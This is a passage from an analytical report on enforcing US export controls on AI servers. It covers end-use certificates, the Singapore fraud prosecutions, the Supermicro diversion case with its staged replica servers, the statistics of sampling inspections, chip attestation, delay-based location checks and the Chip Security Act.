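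Bloomberg also reported in late November that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The report doesn't show that the chips came from Megaspeed. Chinese financing records list a GB300 rack, pledged as security for a $14 million loan, and a GB200 server at the same Shanghai facility, which appears to be the one Bloomberg described. Gigabyte says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export licence (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026). If that is correct, a government approved the export before the racks went missing from their declared destination, and both the government's and the seller's checks on the buyer failed.

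## End-use certificates and the document trail behind them

An end-use certificate is a buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what, often with a promise not to re-export them. A seller asks for one before the sale, along with other checks on the buyer. The signed answers may be false, but an auditor or prosecutor can compare them with later records.

### What the buyer signs

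Certificates vary, but most have the entries below. The example is an invented order of 64 eight-chip H100 servers for a data centre in Johor.

| Entry | Example | Record that could later contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchaser, consignee and end user | The same Malaysian company in all three roles | An invoice for a resale |
| Goods | 64 servers, with the model, price and order number | A packing list with another model or quantity |
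| Place of use | A named hall in Johor | The site's inventory |
| Use | Renting computing power to local businesses | Customer contracts, electricity bills |
| Promises | No transfer or re-export without permission | An export declaration or air waybill |
| Signature | A director's name, title and company stamp | The company register |

More specific entries on an end-use certificate are easier to disprove. "Data-centre use in South-East Asia" would fit almost any use of the servers within the region. Serial numbers are often missing because the buyer may sign before the factory has built the machines. The packing list or invoice can supply them later.

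An officer of the end user should sign the end-use certificate. A distributor buying for a customer can sign for its own part of the sale, but it may not know what the customer plans to do with the chips.

For many licence applications, the EAR require a statement from the purchaser and the ultimate consignee, the last company to receive the goods. They can make it on BIS's form BIS-711, where the consignee states whether it will use the goods itself, build them into a product, resell them in the same country or re-export them. The signers also promise to report any later change. A false statement in a document supporting a licence application can violate the EAR, even if the foreign buyer made it only to the exporter.

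Until November 2026, an ordinary buyer in Singapore or Malaysia needed no licence, so US law generally didn't require a certificate. Server makers had their own reason to ask for one, because a signed certificate could protect them if the buyer lied and there had been no warning sign. That protection gave them little incentive to check whether the buyer was lying.

### Certificates from governments and delivery verification

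A company's certificate is a promise to the seller. Some governments also issue or confirm certificates, and in those cases the importer makes its promise to an authority that can punish it under local law. For most licensed exports to mainland China worth more than $50,000, BIS requires an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. Singapore Customs issues import certificates when foreign suppliers need them.

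An import certificate can be followed by delivery verification, in which the importing country's customs service confirms that the goods arrived:

1. Before shipment, the importer applies to its own authorities for an import certificate. It undertakes to bring the goods into the country and not to send them elsewhere without approval.
2. The exporter gives the certificate to its own government and ships the goods.
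3. On arrival, the importer shows customs the import declaration, invoice and waybill.
4. Customs certifies that the goods entered the country, and the importer sends this document to the exporter.
5. If the document doesn't arrive by the deadline, the exporter's government asks where the goods are.

This procedure works well for detecting goods that never arrive. It could have exposed many of the European goods that left for Kyrgyzstan and apparently stayed in Russia, because Kyrgyz customs would have had nothing to certify. It is much less effective against re-export, because a server can arrive in Malaysia, receive a genuine delivery verification and be flown to Hong Kong a week later.

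BIS stopped requiring import certificates and delivery verification for ordinary licence applications in 2015, though it can still attach reporting conditions to a licence. Reviving both requirements for AI servers would give Malaysia a record of chip importers, which it lacks. But customs officers would usually rely on the importer's papers, and few officers would visit the data centre.

### What a false answer changes

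An end-use certificate does not detect re-export by itself. Suppose a Singapore company bought 64 servers in 2024, planning to resell them, and the seller asked no questions. If neither the company nor its customer had a parent company in a restricted country, reselling the servers within Singapore generally broke no export rule. An investigator who found the resale invoice would have learned where the servers went next but had no offence to charge.

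If the company had certified that it would use the servers itself, the same invoice would contradict the certificate. The lie could be an offence even though the sale needed no licence, and the investigator would not have to show that any server reached China.

The invoice alone may not be enough, because a prosecutor has to show that the buyer knew the statement was false when it signed, and a buyer can sign honestly and change its plans later. A contract with the next customer that predates the signature would be strong evidence, and a resale within days would be fairly strong. A resale a year later, after the buyer had lost its main tenant, would prove little. That resale might still breach the buyer's promise not to transfer the goods, but the breach could be only a contract dispute, as with the EU's "no re-export to Russia" clause.

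### The Singapore server cases

Singapore's prosecutions are the best test of this approach so far. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors had charged five people and six companies by November 2026.

| Date | Accused | Main allegations |
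|---|---|---|
| February and March 2025 | Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, of the Aperia group of companies | Conspiring to defraud Dell and Supermicro |
| February and March 2025 | Li Ming, controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Defrauding Supermicro |
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer | Joining the conspiracy against Dell |
| July 2026 | The same four people, three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | More fraud charges, now including purchases from Asus; money laundering (Wei, Woon and Lim); fraudulent trading (Li) |
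| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Money laundering through the acquisition of 917 servers |

Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). An earlier charge concerned a promise to Supermicro that only the authorised consignee or end users would receive the goods, as Chua reported in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (2025). That wording is typical of an end-use certificate, although the police refer only to "communications" with the suppliers.

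Li allegedly told Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. In March 2025, the charge had been that Li named the company as the end user. Leasing to unnamed customers is a plausible business, but unlike naming an end user, it leaves open who will use the machines. Li also allegedly claimed to be an employee of the company, while the police say Li controlled it. A seller could have asked for proof of that job.

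The investigation started with an anonymous tip, according to K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025), so the false statements apparently did not prompt it. By the time of the raids, the first alleged lie was about 15 months old. Nvidia had apparently stopped relying on signed statements alone by December 2024, when it reportedly asked Dell and Supermicro to audit whether customers in South-East Asia still had their servers (Gao and Hawkins, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, 2025).

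### The 917 servers

The November 2026 charges concern what happened to servers after Aperia International bought them. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that Superphi and NJ Global allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, an average of 22 per transaction. At the price of eight-chip H100 servers, the 917 would be worth about $275 million. Public accounts don't name the server models, and officials have said only that servers in the wider case may contain Nvidia chips.

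Superphi faces six counts and NJ Global 35, all for money laundering rather than fraud. Prosecutors say the two companies had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers they bought were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud on its suppliers. Shi, who was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer, faces 41 counts of the same offence for allegedly consenting to the purchases.

This extends the effect of a false end-use statement to the next buyer. Superphi and NJ Global are not accused of lying to a server maker, and a contract between Dell and Aperia would not normally bind them. But if the charges succeed, a company that buys servers in a hub will have to consider how its seller got them. An honest buyer would have a defence if it had no reason to suspect the earlier lie, so the case may depend on what Shi knew about Aperia's dealings with its suppliers.

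These are all allegations. The first four accused had not entered pleas by 1 July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026). Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

### Why prosecutors charged fraud

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, as Shanmugam repeated in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026). Prosecutors can still charge a person who lies to a supplier there. In the case described in the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), the supplier was the Singapore branch of a Dell company.

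Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to get someone to do something they otherwise would not do. In March 2025, the minister seemed to see Singapore's own agencies as the victims, saying that companies might have misled them, in customs and other documents, about the servers' final destination. The fraud charges police have described since then concern alleged deception of the suppliers. Customs was also investigating possible offences under its own laws.

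Focusing on the suppliers makes the case easier to prove. If Aperia told Dell it would be the end user and then sold the servers to Superphi, the message to Dell and the invoice to Superphi could both be in Singapore. To prove a lie about the final destination, police would need to know where the servers went after they left Singapore, and in March 2025 officials had traced them only as far as Malaysia.

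The Megaspeed inquiry concerned where servers went after Malaysia, so the police needed records from other countries as well as the companies' declarations, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. They found too little evidence to charge the former chief executive over the declarations. Asking about the end user can therefore be more useful to a hub's police than asking about the destination, even though the US government mainly wants to know the destination.

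Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both, and each of Shi's money-laundering charges carries up to 10 years and a fine of S$500,000. Police have also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), which Wei allegedly bought partly with S$38 million from the fraud. A smuggler might more easily treat a fine for a missing export permit as a business cost.

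### Reconciling the documents for one sale

An auditor can test a certificate without waiting for a tip. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through the papers for their sale, much as auditors trace certified timber or palm oil through a supply chain. The exporter's compliance staff, an outside auditor or BIS could do it, and AI models could handle much of the document review. Unlike a search of commercial shipment databases, this audit uses the companies' own files. For servers shipped from the United States, it could work as follows:

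1. Take the serial numbers from the seller's invoices or packing lists and draw a random sample.
2. Compare the export licence with the purchase order, invoice and end-use certificate. The parties, quantities and destination should agree.
3. Check the electronic export filing for the same consignee, value and ECCN, and for the number the government issued when it accepted the filing.
4. Match the air waybill with the airline's tracking record, including the dates, airports, number of pieces and weight.
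5. Check that the warehouse receipt lists the sampled serial numbers.
6. Look for those numbers in the data centre's inventory.

For the invented sale to Johor, the auditor finds these totals:

| Document | Who supplies the figures | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | The exporter, in its application to BIS | 64 |
| End-use certificate | The buyer | 64 |
| Invoice | The seller | 64 |
| Export filing | The seller or its forwarder | 64 |
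| Air waybill | The forwarder and airline | 64 crates |
| Warehouse receipt | The warehouse operator | 64 |
| Site inventory | The buyer | 40 |

The 24 missing servers are worth $7.2 million. The documents are all consistent up to the warehouse, so the auditor can focus on what happened after the servers arrived. They may still be in storage until a second hall opens. The buyer may have returned faulty machines, in which case the manufacturer should have a repair record and Malaysia should have issued an export permit. The buyer may also have sold some to a neighbour, which would now require a US licence unless the neighbour was American.

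The auditor would next ask for the warehouse's release notes. Suppose they show that 40 servers went to the data centre and that a freight forwarder collected the other 24 servers nine days after they arrived. The auditor still doesn't know where those 24 are, but can ask the forwarder for the waybill. If the buyer can't explain the collection, its signed statement that all 64 would run in Johor is probably false.

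A small sample would be enough to notice a gap this large. With 24 of 64 servers missing, the chance that eight randomly chosen ones are all in the inventory is:

(40/64) × (39/63) × … × (33/57) ≈ 1.7%

An auditor who checked eight serial numbers would therefore find at least one missing server about 98% of the time. If only two of the 64 were missing, the chance would fall to 24%, and the auditor would need to check 50 servers to raise it to 95%. Sampling is an inexpensive way to detect large-scale diversion, but it often misses a buyer who sells off only an occasional machine.

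The auditor has to draw the sample from the seller's list. If the auditor picked serial numbers from the site inventory and traced them back, all 40 would match their invoices and the audit would find nothing wrong.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that the EAR's general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs, so a buyer may not have one. BIS does require them from Data Center Validated End Users (data centres it has approved in advance), which must also report twice a year. For other buyers, BIS could make a log a condition of the licence, or the seller could require one in the contract.

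### Forgeries and resales

The easiest documents to fake are the ones the buyer writes. A dishonest buyer can sign a false certificate and then list all 64 serial numbers in a spreadsheet called "site inventory". The numbers would be genuine because they came with the servers. In the example, the buyer exposed its deception by listing only 40.

The airline's own record is probably the hardest to forge. Anyone can alter a PDF of an air waybill, but the auditor can ask the airline for its own copy and tracking data, which a smuggler could change only with help from inside the airline. A delivery verification is similarly hard to fake if the auditor can confirm it with customs. The export filing is less reliable than it looks, because the exporter supplied the information in it.

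Even a record that is hard to forge may contain little information about the goods. The airline's records show that 64 crates weighing about nine tonnes flew to Kuala Lumpur, but not whether they held H100 servers or older machines of the same weight, or what happened after the forwarder collected them. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks alone would work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

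A resale weakens the trail further. The first buyer may have promised the original seller access to its records, but the second buyer usually hasn't promised that seller anything. A sale within one country produces no customs declaration, and the new invoice may list "22 servers" without serial numbers. If the second buyer is abroad, an auditor or BIS may need help from that country's government. Avellar and Grunewald therefore leave indirect sales out of their procedure. They consider it most practical for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

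An audit of Dell's, Supermicro's or Asus's direct sales to Aperia could have shown who placed the orders and what Aperia allegedly claimed about the end user. If the charges are right, the next document for the 917 servers was an invoice from Aperia to Superphi or NJ Global, which the server makers had no reason to receive. An auditor could have found the problem by asking Aperia for a site inventory, but would have needed the two buyers' cooperation to trace the servers further. Singapore's police could search premises and seize phones and computers, but Shanmugam said of where the servers went after Singapore, "we have no visibility beyond our borders".

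## Checking that delivered servers are still in place

Documents can show that 64 servers reached a warehouse in Johor, but somebody has to visit to find out whether they are still there. The visitor may be a US official, one of the seller's employees or an independent auditor. BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. It makes pre-licence checks to see whether the buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications to see whether the goods are where they should be.

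### How BIS carries out an end-use check

BIS's procedure has five steps, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026):

1. A BIS specialist searches export filings, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and proposes a check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The officer who will make the visit arranges it with the US embassy and the host government.
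3. The officer visits the buyer in person, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the findings and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.
5. If the result was poor, the specialist puts the buyer on a watch list and starts any further action.

Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates make most of the visits. Pairs of agents based in the United States, called Sentinel teams, travel to countries that no officer covers. Trade-promotion staff from the Commerce Department also do some checks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned in a report on firearms exports that BIS had given these staff no guidance and so could not be sure they were qualified and impartial.

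For the invented order of 64 servers, an officer could visit the hall in Johor before shipment and check that it has enough power and cooling. After delivery, an officer could compare the machines' serial numbers with the seller's list. But BIS first has to know about the order, and until November 2026 a specialist would usually have needed a tip, intelligence or company records to learn that a server had gone from Taiwan to Malaysia.

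American officers may not enter a building in Malaysia or Singapore without the buyer's cooperation and at least the tolerance of the host government. In mainland China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS moves to put a company on its Unverified List if the host government has held up a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List if another 60 days pass without the check taking place. Asking for consent also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

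### Three ratings and their consequences

The inspector general examined how BIS had enforced its controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS made 676 checks related to those countries, with these results:

| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the rules and any licence require | 544 | None |
| Unfavourable | The officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion | 38 | Watch list and an investigative lead |
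| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer did not cooperate or the goods could not be traced | 94 | Watch list and, in some cases, nomination to the Unverified List |

The watch list is internal, and BIS uses it to screen licence applications more closely. The Unverified List is public. Exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply a company on it, and they must get a signed statement from the company before sending goods that need no licence. The supposed customer for the ALX order of 2023 did not exist at its Singapore address, which would normally lead to an unverified rating.

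BIS often failed to follow up on unfavourable and unverified checks. The inspector general found no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. Specialists never put 15 of the buyers with unverified results on the watch list, and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. One addition took 706 days. Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led to a place on the Unverified List. One company had ignored BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it.

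The records were also poor. Of 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 had no shipping documents or other supporting evidence in BIS's system. For seven of them, staff could not even find the trip report. An officer returning to such a site a year later would have had no photographs or serial numbers to compare with the machines on the floor.

BIS replied that the checks were effective because almost 20% had ended without a favourable rating. The percentage is correct, but most of those checks were incomplete, and only 5.6% of all checks found signs of a violation. Specialists also choose buyers who already look suspicious, so neither figure estimates the rate among ordinary buyers.

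### The number of visits, officers and dollars

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September and is the most recent year with a count. Only 54 were pre-licence checks, and the other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. A House bill reproduced on congress.wiki puts the officers' total for the previous year at over 1,400, so their number of checks has grown, but by less than a comparison with the overall total of 1,840 would suggest.

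BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios (2025). That works out to about 135 checks per officer a year, or more than two a week, for every kind of controlled product. If BIS visited 400 data centres and warehouses with AI servers twice a year, those 800 visits would take up 43% of the checks it currently makes each year.

The agency has been expanding. The figures for 2025 come from Axios and Peters (2026), *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, and the later ones come from Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*. Peters and Kessler are senior BIS officials who were testifying to Congress.

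| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for export enforcement | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 (July 2026) | 65 |

The two counts of officials may not cover exactly the same jobs. The request for BIS as a whole was $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq. Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The servers in the Supermicro case alone cost about 20 times the enforcement budget for 2026.

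The inspector general complained that officers check less than 1% of exported items. BIS objected that most US exports, such as farm products, are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. This objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how many checks would be enough. The inspector general recommended that BIS determine that number for high-risk shipments. BIS refused, arguing that a numerical target would encourage officers to rush.

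### The 2,107 servers in the Supermicro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert Supermicro servers to China. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the company, Steven Chang was the general manager of its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. Prosecutors call the buyer Company-1, and press reports have identified it as OBON of Bangkok.

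Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repackage the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in total, but prosecutors have not published how many reached China.

As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that suggested the buyer had enough data-centre space.

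In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China and that the inspectors saw non-working replicas. The indictment also alleges, according to the Californian broadcaster KION, that one auditor was off-site, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense, and received photographs and videos of the staged servers from Sun instead of inspecting them.

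Commerce officials planned their own inspection for December 2025. The day before, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and others putting labels and serial numbers on some of the same replicas. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

The August count should have raised questions even if every server had been real. The servers counted would have been only a fifth of the total that Epoch AI thinks the buyer received, though some of the rest may have arrived after the count. At $250,000 each, they would have been worth more than $500 million. A company that had bought servers to rent out computing power would need a good reason to leave that many in a warehouse.

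### What Sun admitted and Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The March indictment included the first three charges but not obstruction, which probably concerns the attempt to deceive inspectors. EconoTimes reports that a plea agreement dated 12 November requires Sun to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. Defendants normally sign such agreements before they plead, so the November date may be when the document was filed or published. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027.

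Liaw denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the three deceived the company, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it doesn't prove Liaw's or Chang's part in it, or every detail in the indictment.

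Prosecutors have not said which tests the inspectors ran. The August auditors can't have started up a fair sample of the servers, because the replicas did not work. Prosecutors also don't mention any attempt to identify the chips electronically. Both tests are difficult in a warehouse, where ordinary sockets can't supply enough power for an eight-chip server. It is also unclear whether the December inspectors believed what they saw, because prosecutors call the staging an "attempt to pass" the inspection.

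Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should get the names and credentials of the buyer's representatives in advance, check them on arrival, examine labels for tampering, and make sure that the equipment works.

### How many servers an inspector has to examine

Inspectors can sample machines much as auditors sample serial numbers, and for a large site the arithmetic is simpler. If a share *d* of the servers is missing and the inspector looks for *n* of them, the chance of discovering at least one missing server is:

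chance = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If 10% of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks 22 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 230 for the same chance. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the site's servers, in which case the size of the site makes almost no difference. With 10% missing, checking 22 gives about a 90% chance whether the site has 5,000 servers or 50,000.

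Replicas make the task much harder. If the inspector recognises a replica only with probability *q*, the formula needs *d* × *q* in place of *d*. Suppose replicas have taken the place of half the servers and the inspector has a 5% chance of recognising each one. After 30 servers, the chance of discovering the fraud is:

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.05)^30 ≈ 53%

The next table gives the sample needed for a 90% chance.

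| Share of servers replaced | If the inspector recognises every replica | If the inspector recognises 5% of replicas |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 91 |
| 10% | 22 | 460 |
| 1% | 230 | About 4,600 |

Better tests therefore help more than bigger samples. If switching a machine on exposes 95% of replicas, testing five servers gives a 96% chance of finding at least one replica in the example where half are fake. An inspector who only looks at the machines would need to check more than 100 to have the same chance.

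Even the 53% may be too high, because the formula treats each server as an independent chance of detection. Replicas from one workshop probably look alike, so an inspector who accepts the first will tend to accept the rest. If one inspector in 20 knows what to look for and the others never notice, the chance of detection stays at about 5% however many servers an inspector examines.

### Making a chip prove its identity

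Each advanced Nvidia accelerator contains a unique secret cryptographic key, which an inspector can test through a process called attestation. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A replica has no valid key, and a recording of an earlier answer won't match a new random number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen a site and attestation to confirm the result, since serial-number labels are easy to copy.

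The chip has to be running for attestation, so the inspector needs a data centre or a portable test bench with enough power. The inspector must also rule out an answer sent over the network by another machine, for example by disconnecting the server first. Attestation would then show that a particular accelerator was there on the day of the visit, but the owner could still ship it to Hong Kong afterwards.

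### Calling in chips at short notice

Avellar and Grunewald also propose that BIS require owners to send in chips for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central register, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would test the chips and return them. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, the same as a visit's, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

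The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from a distant data centre, but Hong Kong is only about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur, so the courier's record of where it collected the chip is as important as the arrival time. Staff would also need attestation equipment to detect replicas and chips with swapped labels.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to the work that data centres already do when chips fail. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. This is true for large owners. A company with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so 22 requests would add 5%. A company with 2,000 chips would replace about nine, and 22 requests would be more than twice that. Each request could also put an eight-chip server out of service until a spare arrived, so the researchers suggest that BIS keep a stock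 of replacements.

The other obstacle is that BIS has no complete register of who owns which chip. A complete one would require foreign resellers to report each sale. US diplomatic posts would also need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Inspecting by live video

Video inspection costs less than an on-site visit. Fixed cameras can watch a server hall continuously, or an employee can walk through it with a camera while the auditor directs them. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to monitor nuclear material. For AI servers, Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of both kinds of video inspection as medium.

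The main risk is that the auditor is watching a recording or AI-generated video. To make faking harder, the auditor can ask the employee to open a randomly chosen rack or hold up a code. A camera can sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware, and two fixed cameras can film each other. These measures make the video more trustworthy but don't show that a server works. A convincing replica would look the same on a genuine live feed, so the auditor should combine the video with attestation.

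The auditor also has to be honest and be there in person to choose what to photograph. Sun allegedly made that choice for the absent Supermicro auditor.

Cameras and visits cover only the places that inspectors know about. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. An AI chip inspector can also wrongly report chips as missing when they are at another site. Nvidia says this happened in its first count at Megaspeed.

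### Estimating location from signal delay

A running chip can also help to show where it is. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 kilometres

If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres, so it could be in a data centre in Johor. It can't be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. But if the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres, including in Hong Kong or in Johor on a slow connection. A slow answer therefore can't show that the chip is far away. The time the chip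 needs to calculate its signature adds to the uncertainty.

Owners can interfere with the measurement. They can hide a chip's location by slowing its answers, though slow answers should at least prompt a visit. They can also use unusually direct private lines, which could cause software that assumes normal internet speeds to underestimate the distance. The formula above is safer because it uses the physical speed limit of fibre. An attacker who controlled a landmark server could falsify its timings, so the system would need several landmarks near each high-risk site.

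The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. $12.5 million is about the price of 42 eight-chip H100 servers.

The method's largest gap is that it can't locate chips between the factory and the data centre, because a chip in a crate or on a warehouse shelf has no power or network connection. It therefore could not have shown where the servers were in the Supermicro case, since genuine servers still in their boxes would have been just as unresponsive as servers on a plane to China. BIS could partly close the gap by setting a date by which each chip must come online and sending an officer to check if it does not.

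### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in September 2026, report that it should first appear on Blackwell chips. Other developers had already built a simple prototype for the H100. Nvidia describes its software for managing data-centre equipment as opt-in. An honest owner could use it to reassure a seller or regulator, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it unless a licence or law required it.

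The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would create such a requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The rule would apparently not cover servers already in a hub until somebody sold or moved them.

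Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals as options for the mechanism, so it need not be part of the chip, despite its name. The law's effect would depend heavily on which option Commerce chose. A statement from the buyer would add little to an end-use certificate.

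Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the Supermicro case supports the concern, because staged replicas are meant to fool inspections that the buyer can prepare for. However, the bill also requires the chosen mechanism to allow "reliable verification" as far as practicable, which gives Commerce a basis for insisting on surprise visits.

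The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own project suggest that the basic technique is feasible, though neither has shown how well it withstands an owner determined to defeat it.

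The bill is now close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval negotiators needed to add three of them. Congress had not yet published the final text by 4 December. Even if the bill becomes law that month with its one-year deadline intact, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

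## Combining the checks and estimating what they miss

A single warning sign is usually weak evidence of diversion, because lawful shipments greatly outnumber diverted ones. Two signs together can be strong evidence, but only if they come from separate sources. Estimates of total smuggling also need separate sources, because researchers combine court cases and press reports that may overlap.

### One flag or two

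Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 consignments of AI servers pass through a hub and 20 of them (2%) are going on to a restricted destination. Customs compares each consignment's weight with its declared value, which flags 70% of the diverted consignments and 5% of the lawful ones. A bank then checks who paid for the flagged goods, with the same two rates.

| | Diverted | Lawful | Chance that a consignment in this row is diverted |
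|---|---|---|---|
| All consignments | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged by customs | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| Flagged by customs and the bank | 9.8 | 2.45 | 80% |

With the customs flag alone, the consignment is still more likely to be lawful than not. With both flags, an officer has good reason to open the crate, though a court would want more than an 80% chance that the consignment is unlawful.

Bayes' rule gives the same results and makes it easy to add further checks:

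odds after a flag = odds before × (share of diverted goods flagged ÷ share of lawful goods flagged)

The odds of diversion start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Each flag multiplies them by 70 ÷ 5 = 14, so they are 14 to 49 after one flag and 4 to 1 after two. A clean result changes the odds much less, multiplying them by 30 ÷ 95, or about a third. If customs flags a consignment and the bank then finds nothing wrong, the chance of diversion falls from 22% to 8%, which is still four times the average.

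The chance that a flagged consignment is being diverted depends heavily on how common diversion is to begin with. If only one consignment in 2,000 is diverted, two flags raise the chance to just 9%. A single flag raises it to 78% if one in five is diverted, as might be true of new companies with no known tenants.

Officers also have to decide how many flags to require before holding a consignment. If they hold only consignments that both checks flag, they stop 49% of the diverted ones (0.7 × 0.7) and delay two or three lawful ones. If the bank checks all 1,000 consignments and officers hold any that either check flags, they stop 91% of the diverted ones but delay about 96 lawful ones.

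### When one broker supplies all the papers

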